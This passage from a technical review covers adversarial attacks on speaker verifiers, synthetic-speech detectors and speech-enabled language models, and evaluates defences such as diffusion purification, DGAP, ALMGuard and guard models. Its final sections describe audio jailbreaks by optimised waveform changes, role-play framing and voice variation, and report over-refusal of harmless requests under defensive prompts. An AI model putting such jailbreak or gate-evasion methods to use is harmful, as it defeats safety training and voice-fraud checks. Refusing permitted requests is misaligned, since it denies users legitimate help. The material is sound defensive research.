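| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.28% | 3.73% | 2.48% |
| DAP, short training | 2.51% | 3.34% | 2.32% |
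| DAP, long training | 1.25% | 7.09% | 2.07% |

Plain noise performs nearly as well as the diffusion model in the last two columns. In further tests with the same verifier, using attacks of 10 to 100 steps, noise did better than DAP in six of eight cases. DAP did better in all eight cases when the tests used another verifier.

DAP's clearest advantage was sound quality. On attacked recordings, it scored 3.12 for perceived quality, compared with 1.56 for noise. Five listeners judged 50 purified recordings and heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases and significant noise in 12%.

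### Is denoising necessary?

Three years later, Bai, Chen and colleagues, a group that included all three of DAP's developers, made the comparison with noise in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. They ran AudioPure with and without its denoising network. A 50-step white-box attack, computed without the purifier, raised their verifier's equal error rate from 1.25% on genuine trials to 69.35%.

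| Noise steps | Genuine, full AudioPure | Genuine, noise only | Attacked, full AudioPure | Attacked, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 2.80% | 3.85% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.15% | 4.70% | 4.90% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 5.70% | 7.00% | 5.95% |

With one step, adding noise and then denoising took 7.8% of the recording's duration, while adding noise alone took 0.7%. As a control, the researchers scaled the recording down as the formula requires but added no noise. The error rate under attack stayed at 69.35%. They conclude that the noise provides most of the robustness and that the denoiser is optional.

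The conclusion is plausible, but the denoiser had little chance to help in this experiment. On attacked recordings, AudioPure's output had a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 decibels, compared with 12.42 for speech with plain noise at σ = 0.01, so the denoiser's output was about as noisy as its input. One likely reason, again, is that the public model was trained on single digits, not interviews. Another is that, in the formula as Wu and colleagues define it, even the last step adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

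Better evidence comes from denoisers that do clean up the sound. Bai, Chen and colleagues trained one on the noise from their own purifier. It raised the signal-to-distortion ratio from 13.09 to 21.14 decibels, but the error rate under attack also rose, from 4.45% to 5.45%. They also retrained and retested DAP. They say it starts denoising from the attacked recording without adding noise, although the 2023 paper describes a noising step. DAP's error rates averaged 13% to 19% across three kinds of attack, while those of AudioPure and plain noise stayed below 4%.

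Denoising helps more when the noise is loud enough to make a model perform poorly. The speaker verifier already performed well with the small amount of noise it received, but Wu and colleagues used AudioPure for randomised smoothing, with noise loud enough to severely degrade the speech. At their louder setting, an ordinary digit classifier gave a correct, certified answer for 8% of recordings without a denoiser and 27% with one. At the quieter setting, the figures were 30% and 45%.

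### A network that chooses the noise

If noise does most of the work, a network might learn to add better noise. Bai, Chen and colleagues replaced the random noise in the diffusion formula with a mixture:

noise = λ · d(x) + √(1 − λ²) · ε_noise

Here d(x) is a pattern that a network computes for each recording, and λ, set to 0.7, controls how much of it enters the mixture. The researchers borrow the term "positive-incentive noise" for noise that makes a task easier.

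Training keeps the verifier fixed and adjusts only the noise predictor:

1. Take a genuine recording and compute an attacked version of it.
2. Add predicted noise to both.
3. Use the verifier to score how similar each noisy version is to the clean original.
4. Adjust the predictor to raise both scores until they reach 0.9, with a penalty for large noise.

The training attacks all targeted one verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, and limited the total energy of the change to the audio. The next table compares the resulting purifier with older ones on that verifier. The third column gives the lowest and highest averages across three white-box attacks. FAKEBOB tries to get an impostor accepted, so its column gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

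| Purifier | Genuine trials | White-box attacks | FAKEBOB success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 59.1–63.7% | 76.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.4–3.6% | 2.87% |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.4–3.6% | 3.13% |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.02 | 4.35% | 5.0–5.1% | 2.53% |
| Noise predictor, one step | 1.75% | 3.0–3.6% | 3.40% |
| Noise predictor, two steps | 2.40% | 3.2–3.5% | 2.40% |

Using a learned predictor instead of plain noise improved robustness very little, but the one-step version led to far fewer errors on genuine trials. According to its noise schedule, the two-step version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.035, yet it harmed genuine trials less than plain noise at 0.02. The predictor therefore does seem to add noise that disrupts the verifier less.

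Diffusion purification lowered FAKEBOB's success from 76.60% to 2.40%, but plain noise at σ = 0.02 lowered it almost as far, to 2.53%, and one neural codec matched the 2.40%. The attackers appear to have queried the verifier without its purifier. A real black-box attacker would query the protected system, as the attackers did in Chen and colleagues' tests of speaker recognition.

The predictor also protected three verifiers that it had not trained on. A new attack on each one raised its error rate to between 57% and 70%, and the predictor brought this down to 2.90%, 0.70% and 0.70%. Genuine error rates rose only slightly, for example from 0.20% to 0.35%. The whole purifier therefore transfers between verifiers, but it is unclear whether the learned part does. The random part of the mixture would protect any model, and the test did not include plain noise for comparison.

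Comparing the verifier's score before and after purification can also detect attacks here. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine recordings, the one-step predictor caught 96.60% of attacked recordings, and plain noise caught 94.55%. This false-alarm rate is much lower than in the sentence experiment, but the attackers again did not know about the purifier.

### When the attacker knows the purifier

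Bai, Chen and colleagues test an informed attack, in which the attackers have the purifier's design and weights and compute gradients through the purifier and verifier together for 50 steps. The table gives equal error rates on the attacked trials. For the last column, the researchers tested the recordings from this attack on the verifier without the purifier.

| Purifier | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed | Informed attack, purifier removed |
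|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| Noise predictor, one step | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| Noise predictor, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| Predictor and retrained denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.10% |
| Predictor without diffusion weighting | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |

Every purifier did worse, and plain noise went from one of the best to one of the worst. The version in the last row, which adds the network's noise to the recording at full strength, did even worse. The two-step predictor did best, but its lead over AudioPure is about one percentage point, too small to mean much in a single test.

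The gap between plain noise and AudioPure is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that AudioPure's denoiser made almost no difference to sound quality or error rates. Here the denoiser seems to cut the error rate by three-quarters. It may simply distort the gradient that the attacker needs, as Hyperprior did.

The way the attack handled random noise could also explain the gap. Recordings that fooled the verifier behind plain noise failed once the noise was removed. This would happen if the attack had used the same random values as the test, which a real attacker could not know. In that case, the 41.60% would be too pessimistic. Sending those recordings through plain noise and AudioPure with fresh random values would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, the table is weak evidence that denoising or learning makes a purifier safer than plain noise.

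The informed attack may also have been too weak against the other purifiers. The paper doesn't mention averaging the gradient over several random draws, which kept strengthening attacks on randomised defences in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The paper tests only one method, one budget and one verifier. An equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen after the attack, but a bank sets its threshold beforehand, so it might admit more than 9.35% of impostors.

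### Costs, and attacks the noise cannot cover

The noise predictor processes a recording in about 1.4% of its duration, and one-step AudioPure in about 5% on the same hardware, so either is fast enough for a telephone call. In earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, however, three diffusion steps took one second for a one-second recording, ten times as long as recognition alone.

Since no single t suits every attack, the purifier could choose one for each recording. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes adding more noise to inputs that the diffusion model estimates are further from clean data. When Bai, Chen and colleagues added this method to AudioPure, error rates under attack rose slightly, and processing a recording took longer than playing it.

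The purified speech sounds poor. On attacked recordings, the perceived-quality score fell from 3.78 to 1.61 with the one-step predictor and to 1.17 with the two-step version. Adding the retrained denoiser raised it to 3.59, but that combination's error rate reached 20.60% against an informed attacker. A verifier can avoid this trade-off between quality and security by purifying a copy and keeping the original for people to hear, but this doesn't help when a call has to sound natural after purification.

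A good recogniser can still transcribe most words correctly after this amount of noise is added. A large Whisper model had a WER of 3.14% on clean LibriSpeech recordings after the one-step predictor and 3.88% without it. DeepSpeech lost far more accuracy in Kühne and colleagues' experiment, so the loss depends heavily on which recogniser receives the purified audio. But the attacks in the 2026 study targeted the speaker verifier, and the Whisper test doesn't show whether the predictor would protect a recogniser.

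How much accuracy is lost on unattacked recordings also depends on the task. Detectors of synthetic speech rely on faint traces, and Kayhan and Yan found that adding noise raised one detector's equal error rate on unattacked recordings from 1.17% to at least 9.83%.

AudioPure seems more general than the noise predictor because it learned only from ordinary speech, while the noise predictor learned from one kind of attack. The attacks in the noise predictor's tests all made small additions to the waveform, which noise covers well. Noise is less effective against Kenansville, which removes parts of the speech, or against an audible burst like the one that silences Whisper. An attacker who generates new audio from altered speech features could also make changes that survive the noise because they resemble speech.

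Purification can also work against speakers. *De-AntiFake* (2025) applies it to the protective noise that people add to their recordings to prevent voice cloning.

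## Protecting detectors of synthetic speech from attack

A purifier that preserves the qualities of a voice also preserves them in a cloned voice, and a good clone can match the enrolled user closely enough to pass a speaker verifier. Developers of voice login therefore add a second model to detect synthetic or replayed speech. This detector is usually a neural network too, so an attacker can compute a change to fake audio that makes it pass as genuine.

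### Why voice login needs a second check

Attacks on speaker verifiers predate voice cloning. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found in the 1990s that playing back a recording could get past early systems. Cloning software now needs only a few seconds of someone's speech.

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015, measures how well detectors detect synthetic speech. In the fifth challenge, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' own speaker-verification system had an equal error rate of about 5% when the impostors were other people speaking normally, and much higher rates when they used synthetic speech.

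Developers combine the detector and the verifier in three main ways:

- In a tandem system, each model has its own threshold, and a recording has to pass both.
- In score fusion, a formula turns the two scores into one, which the system compares with a single threshold.
- In an end-to-end system, one network takes the new recording and the enrolled one and produces a single score.

A tandem system is easy to understand, but either model can reject a genuine user. If each wrongly rejects 3% of genuine attempts, and their mistakes are unrelated, the system rejects about 5.9% of them. For this reason, *t-DCF* (2018) proposed measuring the combined cost of both models' errors, whereas earlier challenges had ranked detectors on their own.

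The formula for combining the two scores also affects security. With a weighted average, a very close voice match can make up for a suspicious detector score, which helps an attacker with a good voice clone. One of the best teams in the challenge used the lower of the two scores instead, so a recording had to score well on both.

Adding a detector helps only if it can recognise the fakes it is given. The challenge gave each complete system an error score, on which a system that accepts every recording gets 1 and a perfect system gets 0. The organisers' verifier alone scored 0.69. Fusing it with AASIST, a detector that had done well on earlier data, lowered the score only to 0.68, while the best entry scored 0.08.

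### Filters that disguise a fake

In *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2023) trace research on attacking detectors of synthetic speech back several years. Many of these attacks add a small change to each recording, as attacks on recognisers do. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) used a filter instead.

A filter of this kind replaces each sample with a weighted sum of nearby samples, much as a microphone or a room alters sound. The attacker computes one short set of weights for each speech synthesiser and can reuse it on recordings of any length. Panariello and colleagues report that the filter made detectors perform about ten times worse, even when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals, while preserving the speaker's voice. Combined systems resisted the attack better when their detectors used self-supervised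 models such as wav2vec 2.0.

This attack is hard to stop with several of the defences discussed so far. Filtering can greatly alter loud parts of a recording, so the total change may exceed any small perturbation budget and any radius that randomised smoothing has certified.

A second filter, from *Malacopula* (2024), targets the verifier instead. It made fakes more effective against all three speaker verifiers tested, but detectors easily spotted the filtered fakes. This supports using a detector and a verifier together, since a change that fools one can reveal the fake to the other. However, the tests used clean recordings made under controlled conditions.

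### Adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5 was the first ASVspoof challenge to include adversarial attacks. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test used Malafide, Malacopula or both. The recordings come from nearly 2,000 speakers using their own equipment. Detectors in the closed track could learn only from the challenge's training data, while the open track also allowed models pretrained on other speech.

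Across all 16 attacks, AASIST had an equal error rate of 29.12%, compared with 8.61% for the best closed entry and 2.59% for the best open entry. A longer paper also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) compared the same synthetic speech with and without the filters to isolate their effect. Its error measure counts a rejected genuine recording as nearly twice as bad as an accepted fake.

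In the closed track, Malafide substantially raised the detection cost, a weighted measure of errors, for fakes from one modern speech synthesiser. Malacopula did less damage to detectors, and the best detector caught the filtered fakes more easily than unfiltered ones. For complete systems with a verifier, Malacopula raised the median cost by more than 0.1. In the open track, the gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes was much smaller.

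Malacopula remained difficult for some detectors with pretrained models. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) describes a challenge entry with an overall equal error rate of 5.02%. Its error rates were about 5% on the four attacks that used Malacopula, higher than on the others. The varied recording conditions may explain why these fakes were less obvious than in the original tests.

But the hardest fakes in the challenge were made without adversarial changes, by MaryTTS in the closed track (an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech) and by YourTTS in the open track (a public voice-cloning model). *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern for its detector, with an equal error rate of 4.97% on one attack with Malacopula and 7.74% on the unfiltered YourTTS fakes. An attacker may do better by choosing a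 synthesiser unfamiliar to the detector than by computing an adversarial change.

The challenge is also a mild test of adversarial robustness. The people who supplied the fakes tuned them against stand-in detectors because they had no access to the competing ones. The results therefore measure how well attacks transfer to unfamiliar detectors, and an attacker with a copy of the target detector could probably do more harm.

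A detector with a low error rate could still make bad decisions. The best open entry scored every recording between 0 and 1, but the organisers had set the threshold for one of their measures in advance at about -0.64. At that threshold, the detector would have accepted every fake, so a bank that installed it without checking the threshold would have had no protection. Wang and colleagues showed that a simple rescaling of the scores largely fixed the problem.

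### Training on attacked fakes and combining detectors

One remedy is adversarial training, in which the training examples include synthetic speech altered to fool the detector. Kayhan and Yan cite Kawa and colleagues, who trained detectors this way in 2023. Kayhan and Yan raise the usual objection that the protection is often limited to the attacks used in training, and add that a company may be unable to retrain a detector it has bought.

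Most of the best ASVspoof 5 entries combined several detectors, sometimes as many as twelve, usually by averaging their scores. The detectors had different network designs or took different inputs, such as the raw waveform and a spectrogram. Combining them should help if a change that fools one detector leaves another unaffected. The challenge results can't show how much it helped against adversarial attacks, though, because the entries also differed in their training and design.

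Combining detectors protects less if their mistakes overlap. Kayhan and Yan cite experiments by Farooq and colleagues in which adversarial changes designed to fool one detector also fooled others. Wu, Kang and colleagues report that attackers can make this more likely by computing a change against several models at once. Someone with copies of all the detectors could also attack their average score directly, as attackers did with the several transcripts used in the temporal dependency test.

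### How purification can hide a fake

Purification avoids retraining, but the usual purifiers suit speech recognition, where they can replace fine detail as long as the speech stays intelligible. A synthetic-speech detector may need that detail, because modern synthesisers reproduce the words and the voice accurately and leave only faint traces of synthesis elsewhere.

A diffusion purifier trained only on natural speech may also make fakes harder to detect. Because it rebuilds every recording to resemble its training data, it may make an obvious fake more natural, even one without any adversarial change.

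In their October 2026 study, Kayhan and Yan tried to remove adversarial changes while preserving both the traces in fakes and the character of genuine speech. They trained their purifier on real and synthetic speech so that it would learn to reproduce both. They also varied the strength of purification, because a setting strong enough to remove an attack can damage a recording that nobody has attacked.

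### Choosing the strength for each recording

Their method, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), relies on the fragility of adversarial changes. A little purification should barely alter the detector's score for an ordinary recording, real or fake, but should sharply lower the score of a fake that an attacker has disguised. Let s(v) be the detector's score for recording v, where a higher score means more likely to be genuine. DGAP then works in three stages:

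1. Probe: purify a copy of the recording lightly, giving v′, and calculate the gap d = s(v) − s(v′).
2. Gate: compare d with a threshold η = μ + γσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap for recordings without adversarial changes, and γ controls how cautious the gate is.
3. Purify: if d is larger than η, purify the original recording strongly and give the result to the detector. Otherwise, give the detector the original.

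Suppose ordinary recordings have an average gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and γ is 2. The threshold is then 0.5. A disguised fake that scores 2.0 before the probe and -1.0 after it has a gap of 3.0, so DGAP purifies it strongly. A plain fake that scores -3.0 before and -3.1 after has a gap of 0.1, so DGAP does not purify it and its traces stay intact.

WaveGuard compares transcripts in a similar way, and speaker verification researchers had already compared scores before and after rebuilding a recording with a vocoder. Unlike these methods, DGAP responds to an alarm by purifying the recording instead of rejecting the user. A false alarm therefore leads to unnecessary purification, so it matters less that genuine recordings far outnumber attacks.

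The purifier works on the spectrogram, which it treats as an image. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned a public image diffusion model on 55,001 pieces of spectrogram. The model rebuilds only the strength of each frequency. The system then turns the result back into sound with the original phase, so any part of an attack in the phase survives.

### Results against attackers who do not know about DGAP

Kayhan and Yan tested three detectors on 600 fakes and 600 genuine recordings from *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the database for an earlier challenge. They chose fakes that the detectors had classified correctly, then computed white-box changes to make them pass as genuine. Two of the three attacks used projected gradient descent, one limiting the change to each sample to 0.005 and the other limiting the change's total energy. The third was Carlini and Wagner's. Between 73% and 100% of the changes succeeded.

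They compared DGAP with nine other defences, six of which appear in the table. The figures are equal error rates, and the "attacked" columns give the average over the three attacks. DiffPure and WavePurifier used the same trained purifier as DGAP but applied it to every recording.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked | Res-TSSDNet, clean | Res-TSSDNet, attacked |
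|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17% | 52.61% | 1.25% | 22.74% | 2.17% | 48.68% |
| Quantisation | 4.08% | 5.50% | 2.17% | 14.59% | 8.33% | 28.14% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2.75% | 37.50% | 1.83% | 20.92% | 4.50% | 46.01% |
| Band-pass filter | 2.58% | 12.61% | 1.83% | 15.16% | 3.08% | 30.19% |
| Added noise | 9.83% | 26.94% | 1.67% | 22.65% | 24.42% | 29.97% |
| DiffPure | 4.11% | 8.45% | 3.17% | 8.09% | 4.50% | 25.19% |
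| WavePurifier | 3.83% | 9.25% | 3.50% | 8.23% | 4.33% | 23.65% |
| DGAP | 1.83% | 3.78% | 1.67% | 3.51% | 2.83% | 18.82% |

Without a defence, the attacks raised AASIST's error rate from 1.17% to 52.61%. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to score the attacked fakes as more genuine than real speech. DGAP had the lowest average error rate under attack for all three detectors, and it raised the error rate on clean recordings by less than one percentage point.

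Defences that had worked well elsewhere did badly here. Linear predictive coding was one of WaveGuard's two most resistant transformations, but it barely helped two of the three detectors. Added noise provided most of the protection in speaker verification, yet it raised Res-TSSDNet's error rate on clean recordings more than tenfold. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, it raised RawGAT-ST's error rate from 20.70% with no defence to 37.92%.

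In a separate test, Kayhan and Yan applied DGAP's strong setting to every recording, without the gate. AASIST's error rate was 6.30% on clean recordings and 24.40% under the attack with a per-sample limit, compared with 2.30% and 9.30% with the gate. The gate also helps under attack because the genuine recordings in the test mostly reach the detector unchanged, which makes them easier to tell from fakes.

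The comparison favours DGAP in one respect. Kayhan and Yan used one setting per detector for all three attacks, and they chose it with development recordings that carried the same three kinds of attack, although they say that the defender knows nothing about the attack. DGAP's performance against other kinds, such as the Malafide filter, is unknown. None of the nine alternatives was an adversarially trained detector, so the study doesn't show whether purification is better than retraining.

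The gate raises more false alarms with some detectors than with others. It flagged at least 90% of attacked fakes with all three detectors, but it also flagged 23.9% of unattacked recordings with Res-TSSDNet, compared with 5.1% with AASIST and 2.1% with RawGAT-ST.

DGAP is also too slow for a telephone call. On a professional graphics card, the probe took 6 to 9 seconds per recording, and strong purification took another 24 to 45 seconds. This difference in processing time could help an attacker, who might learn from a long delay that the gate had flagged a recording and then try a different change.

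### When the attacker knows about the gate

Kayhan and Yan also ran an adaptive attack on AASIST and RawGAT-ST, using 120 fakes and 120 genuine recordings. The attacker ran the whole process of probing, gating and purifying at every step, and tried to raise the final score. The attack got its gradient by using the crude surrogate and averaging over eight random draws. The attackers also knew about the other defences in the table.

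| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 64.17% | 0.83% | 23.33% |
| Quantisation | 3.33% | 16.67% | 0.83% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 1.67% | 23.33% | 1.67% | 14.17% |
| DiffPure | 2.50% | 26.67% | 4.17% | 14.17% |
| DGAP | 0.00% | 25.00% | 0.83% | 13.33% |

DGAP still reduced the damage, but its error rate was far higher than the 4% it had achieved against the same type of attack when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Simple rounding did better than DGAP on AASIST. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP beat the band-pass filter and DiffPure by 0.83 percentage points, or one recording in 120.

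The attack worked mainly by evading the gate. It kept the gap between the two scores just below the threshold, so the gate flagged about a third of the attacked fakes, down from more than 90%. The rest reached the detector unpurified.

A stronger attack would probably do better. The crude surrogate leaves out both the diffusion model and the gate's yes-or-no decision, and better surrogates have already exposed weaknesses in DiffPure for images. The attack took only 20 steps, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge more steps or random draws could raise the error rates. As a defence, they suggest randomising the strength of the probe or using several probes. Choosing a random fraction of the recording gave the temporal dependency test little protection, so a probe of random strength would need to be tested against an attacker who prepares for several strengths at once.

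Even a perfect purifier could only restore a detector's original performance, so the detector would still miss any fakes it would have missed without the attack. AASIST had an error rate of 1.17% on the older recordings in this study, but 29.12% in ASVspoof 5, where the organisers had trained it on the challenge's own data.

### One recording, several tasks

A bank's telephone service may use the same recording to transcribe a request, verify the speaker and check for synthetic speech. A single front end for all three tasks would be simpler and cheaper, but audio processing that helps one model can harm another.

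The clearest evidence comes from EnCodec, a neural codec that removed most of the errors the attack had caused in Whisper's transcripts in Prescott and colleagues' non-adaptive test. The ASVspoof 5 organisers compressed some of their genuine and fake recordings with EnCodec and found that, alone or combined with MP3, it made fakes harder to detect than any other compression did. For the better half of the open entries, the median detection cost was 0.26 with EnCodec and below 0.2 with other compression.

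A likely reason is that EnCodec generates the fine detail of every recording with the same network. This hides the traces left by a synthesiser and may also add the codec's own traces to genuine speech. Using the codec as a front end for the whole telephone service could make the transcript more reliable but a cloned voice harder to detect.

The size of this conflict depends on the detector. The October 2026 detector had error rates between 2.88% and 3.49% across ten kinds of compression, including EnCodec. A company could therefore reduce the conflict by choosing a detector that stays accurate on audio processed by its front end. However, these figures don't show how such a detector would perform if an attacker targeted the codec and detector together.

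Giving each model its own copy of the recording avoids the conflict more directly. The recogniser could receive a heavily purified copy, while the detector receives the original unless its gate flags the recording. But DGAP's gate responds only to changes in the detector's score. It might miss an attack on the verifier that leaves that score steady, so the verifier would need its own defence. Attackers can also target both models. In the open track of ASVspoof 5, the hardest adversarial attack for complete systems combined the Malafide and Malacopula filters.

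DGAP's basic procedure could be useful beyond detectors, since a verifier also produces a score that light purification might shift. Each model would still need its own threshold and purification strength, and probably its own training data for the purifier. A speech recogniser would also need a different signal, because it outputs a sentence rather than a single score.

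## Defending language models that listen to speech

A speech-enabled language model answers a recording instead of transcribing or scoring it, so an attack can do a different kind of harm. The model may process every word of a dangerous request correctly and then give help that its developers trained it to refuse. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. A defence has to stop jailbreaks without making the model refuse harmless requests.

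### From sound to answer

Most of these models join an audio network to an existing language model:

1. An audio encoder, often the one from Whisper, turns the recording's mel spectrogram into a sequence of vectors.
2. An adapter converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text, in which each token is also a vector, called an embedding.
3. The system puts the audio vectors and the embeddings of any written instructions into one sequence.
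4. The language model takes this sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, write the probability of an answer made up of tokens x₁ to x_N as

P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁, Encoder(a))

where a is the recording. The formula contains no transcript. The language model therefore receives information that a transcript would lose, such as tone of voice, but it also receives adversarial changes that leave the words intact. A text filter has nothing to check unless the developer adds a separate recogniser.

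Djanibekov and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, on 246 harmful requests. Neither model complied with any of the spoken requests, even with random noise added, and the underlying language models refused all of them in writing. When the researchers used projected gradient descent to optimise a small change to each recording, Qwen2-Audio complied with 79% of the requests and LLaMA-Omni with 92%.

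An earlier study, *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), reported similar success for white-box attacks, at 90% on average, but changes transferred from another model succeeded only 10% of the time.

### Attacks that leave nothing to filter out

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by what they change:

- Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, for example by placing a request inside a story.
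- Acoustic attacks change how the speaker says it, including the accent, the emotion or the language.
- Signal attacks alter the waveform, either with small optimised changes or with ordinary processing such as compression.
- Embedding attacks target the model's internal representation of the sound.

Purification can remove small optimised changes to the waveform, but a semantic attack contains no such changes. The harmful part is the speech itself, so the attack survives any purifier that preserves the words. Purification has the same limitation when an attack uses an unusual accent or an angry voice, since neither is an adversarial change to the waveform.

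In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested three optimised signal attacks and three semantic attacks on four models. The table shows the average success rate for each kind of attack, and the last column gives Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on ordinary speech.

| Defence | Signal attacks | Semantic attacks | WER, ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 32.9% | 6.85% |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 33.2% | 12.14% |
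| Smoothing | 25.3% | 31.5% | 8.72% |
| Downsampling | 24.6% | 32.0% | 7.85% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 26.1% | 24.4% | 33.12% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 23.4% | 19.8% | 15.83% |
| ALMGuard | 4.8% | 24.4% | 8.70% |

Noise, smoothing and downsampling at least halved the success of signal attacks but had almost no effect on semantic ones. Written instructions helped against both but made transcription much worse. Jin and colleagues suspect that the instructions made Qwen2-Audio refuse to transcribe ordinary recordings.

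### ALMGuard: an adversarial change that helps the defender

ALMGuard, in the bottom row, uses the attacker's own method for the opposite purpose. The developer searches for one fixed pattern δ that makes the model more likely to refuse when the system adds it to a jailbreak's mel spectrogram:

minimise over δ the average of L(f(M(x) + m · δ), refusal), with every value of δ between -0.5 and 0.5

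Here M(x) is the mel spectrogram of an attacked recording x. The mask m is 1 in 48 of the 128 frequency bands and 0 in the rest, so the pattern affects only those 48. To choose them, Jin and colleagues give each band a score:

score = (effect of the band on refusal) / (effect of the band on transcription)

Both effects are measured by average gradient size. Changing a band with a high score should encourage refusal without making speech harder to recognise. Without the mask, the pattern raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate to 26.85%. With the mask, the rate was 8.70%.

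Jin and colleagues computed the pattern from 50 harmful requests and three of the six attacks. It also worked well against the one signal attack it had not been optimised for, lowering that attack's success rate from 29.3% to 1.9%. It lowered the success rate of a persuasion-based semantic attack, which it had also not been optimised for, only from 41.2% to 36.0%. The abstract reports a success rate of 4.6%, which matches the result for a single signal attack, while the average over all six attacks was 14.6%.

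The paper also offers a proof that the defence generalises. With probability 1 − α, the average loss on new attacks is at most the average loss on n training examples plus

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

With 150 examples and 95% confidence, this term is 0.11 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. But the bound applies to a pattern chosen independently of the examples, and ALMGuard optimised its pattern on them. The bound also assumes that new attacks come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not cover unfamiliar kinds of attack.

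ALMGuard did much worse when attackers knew the pattern and included it in their search. Jin and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-Omni with one signal attack, which succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% of the time against ALMGuard when the attacker ignored it. The adaptive version succeeded about two-thirds of the time, based on their report that its success was 11.9% lower than the original attack's. The other defences did worse, with attacks succeeding more than 70% of the time, but ALMGuard's result hardly supports the paper's claim of strong robustness.

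There is also some doubt about the choice of frequency bands. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that which bands seemed important to one attack on Qwen2-Audio depended on how they divided the spectrum. They checked the bands ALMGuard selects, but the result was inconclusive, and they did not test how well those bands serve the purpose ALMGuard chose them for.

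### Screening requests and instructing the model

A guard is a separate model that checks each request and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. A developer can also write a defensive prompt, which tells the language model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Feng and colleagues compared the two on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests they had converted to speech. The guard was VoiceShield, a classifier based on Whisper.

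| Type of request | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unaltered | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Placed in a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Hidden among harmless requests | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Voice or language varied, 20 attempts | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Audio processed, 20 attempts | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
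| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The first six rows give the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. In the two rows with 20 attempts, an attack counts as successful if any attempt works, so these figures measure what a persistent attacker can achieve.

The guard stopped nearly all explicit jailbreaks and did better on them than on unaltered harmful requests, perhaps because the jailbreak wording made them easier to detect. It did little against attacks that varied the voice or language. About six in seven of those recordings were not in English, so part of the weakness may come from how the guard handles other languages rather than accents or emotions.

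The defensive prompt protected the models better against every attack except explicit jailbreaks, but with it they refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Some of these requests were about sensitive subjects, such as a fictional story about drugs, so the models would probably refuse fewer everyday questions.

The guard added 0.136 seconds per request, but it saved time on requests that every model rejected, because it blocked 46% of them before the language model ran. The average time for these requests, excluding grading of the answers, fell from 2.1 to 1.3 seconds. For requests that every model answered, the average rose from 5.4 to 5.9 seconds. With the prompt, that average was 4.1 seconds, but it covers only two of the 200 requests, compared with 23 without the prompt, because all ten models rarely answered the same request when the prompt was in place.

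Feng and colleagues did not test optimised changes to the waveform or attackers who knew the defence's internals. Their results therefore complement the tests of ALMGuard. Neither study supports using a single defence against every kind of attack.

A better guard might consider the sound as well as the words. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes one that does, and reports that guards relying on transcripts often miss harmful non-speech sounds. It found the largest improvements for recordings that are dangerous because of the combination of voice and content, such as imitations of public figures.

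### SPIRIT: replacing the activations that noise disturbs

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes filters placed in front of a model from defences that change its parameters or internal representations. SPIRIT, a defence of the second kind, changes activations (the numbers a network's neurons produce as it processes an input) without retraining the model.

To find the neurons most affected by an attack, Djanibekov and colleagues compare each neuron's activations on clean and attacked versions of a recording:

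ΔA = (1/L) Σₙ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|

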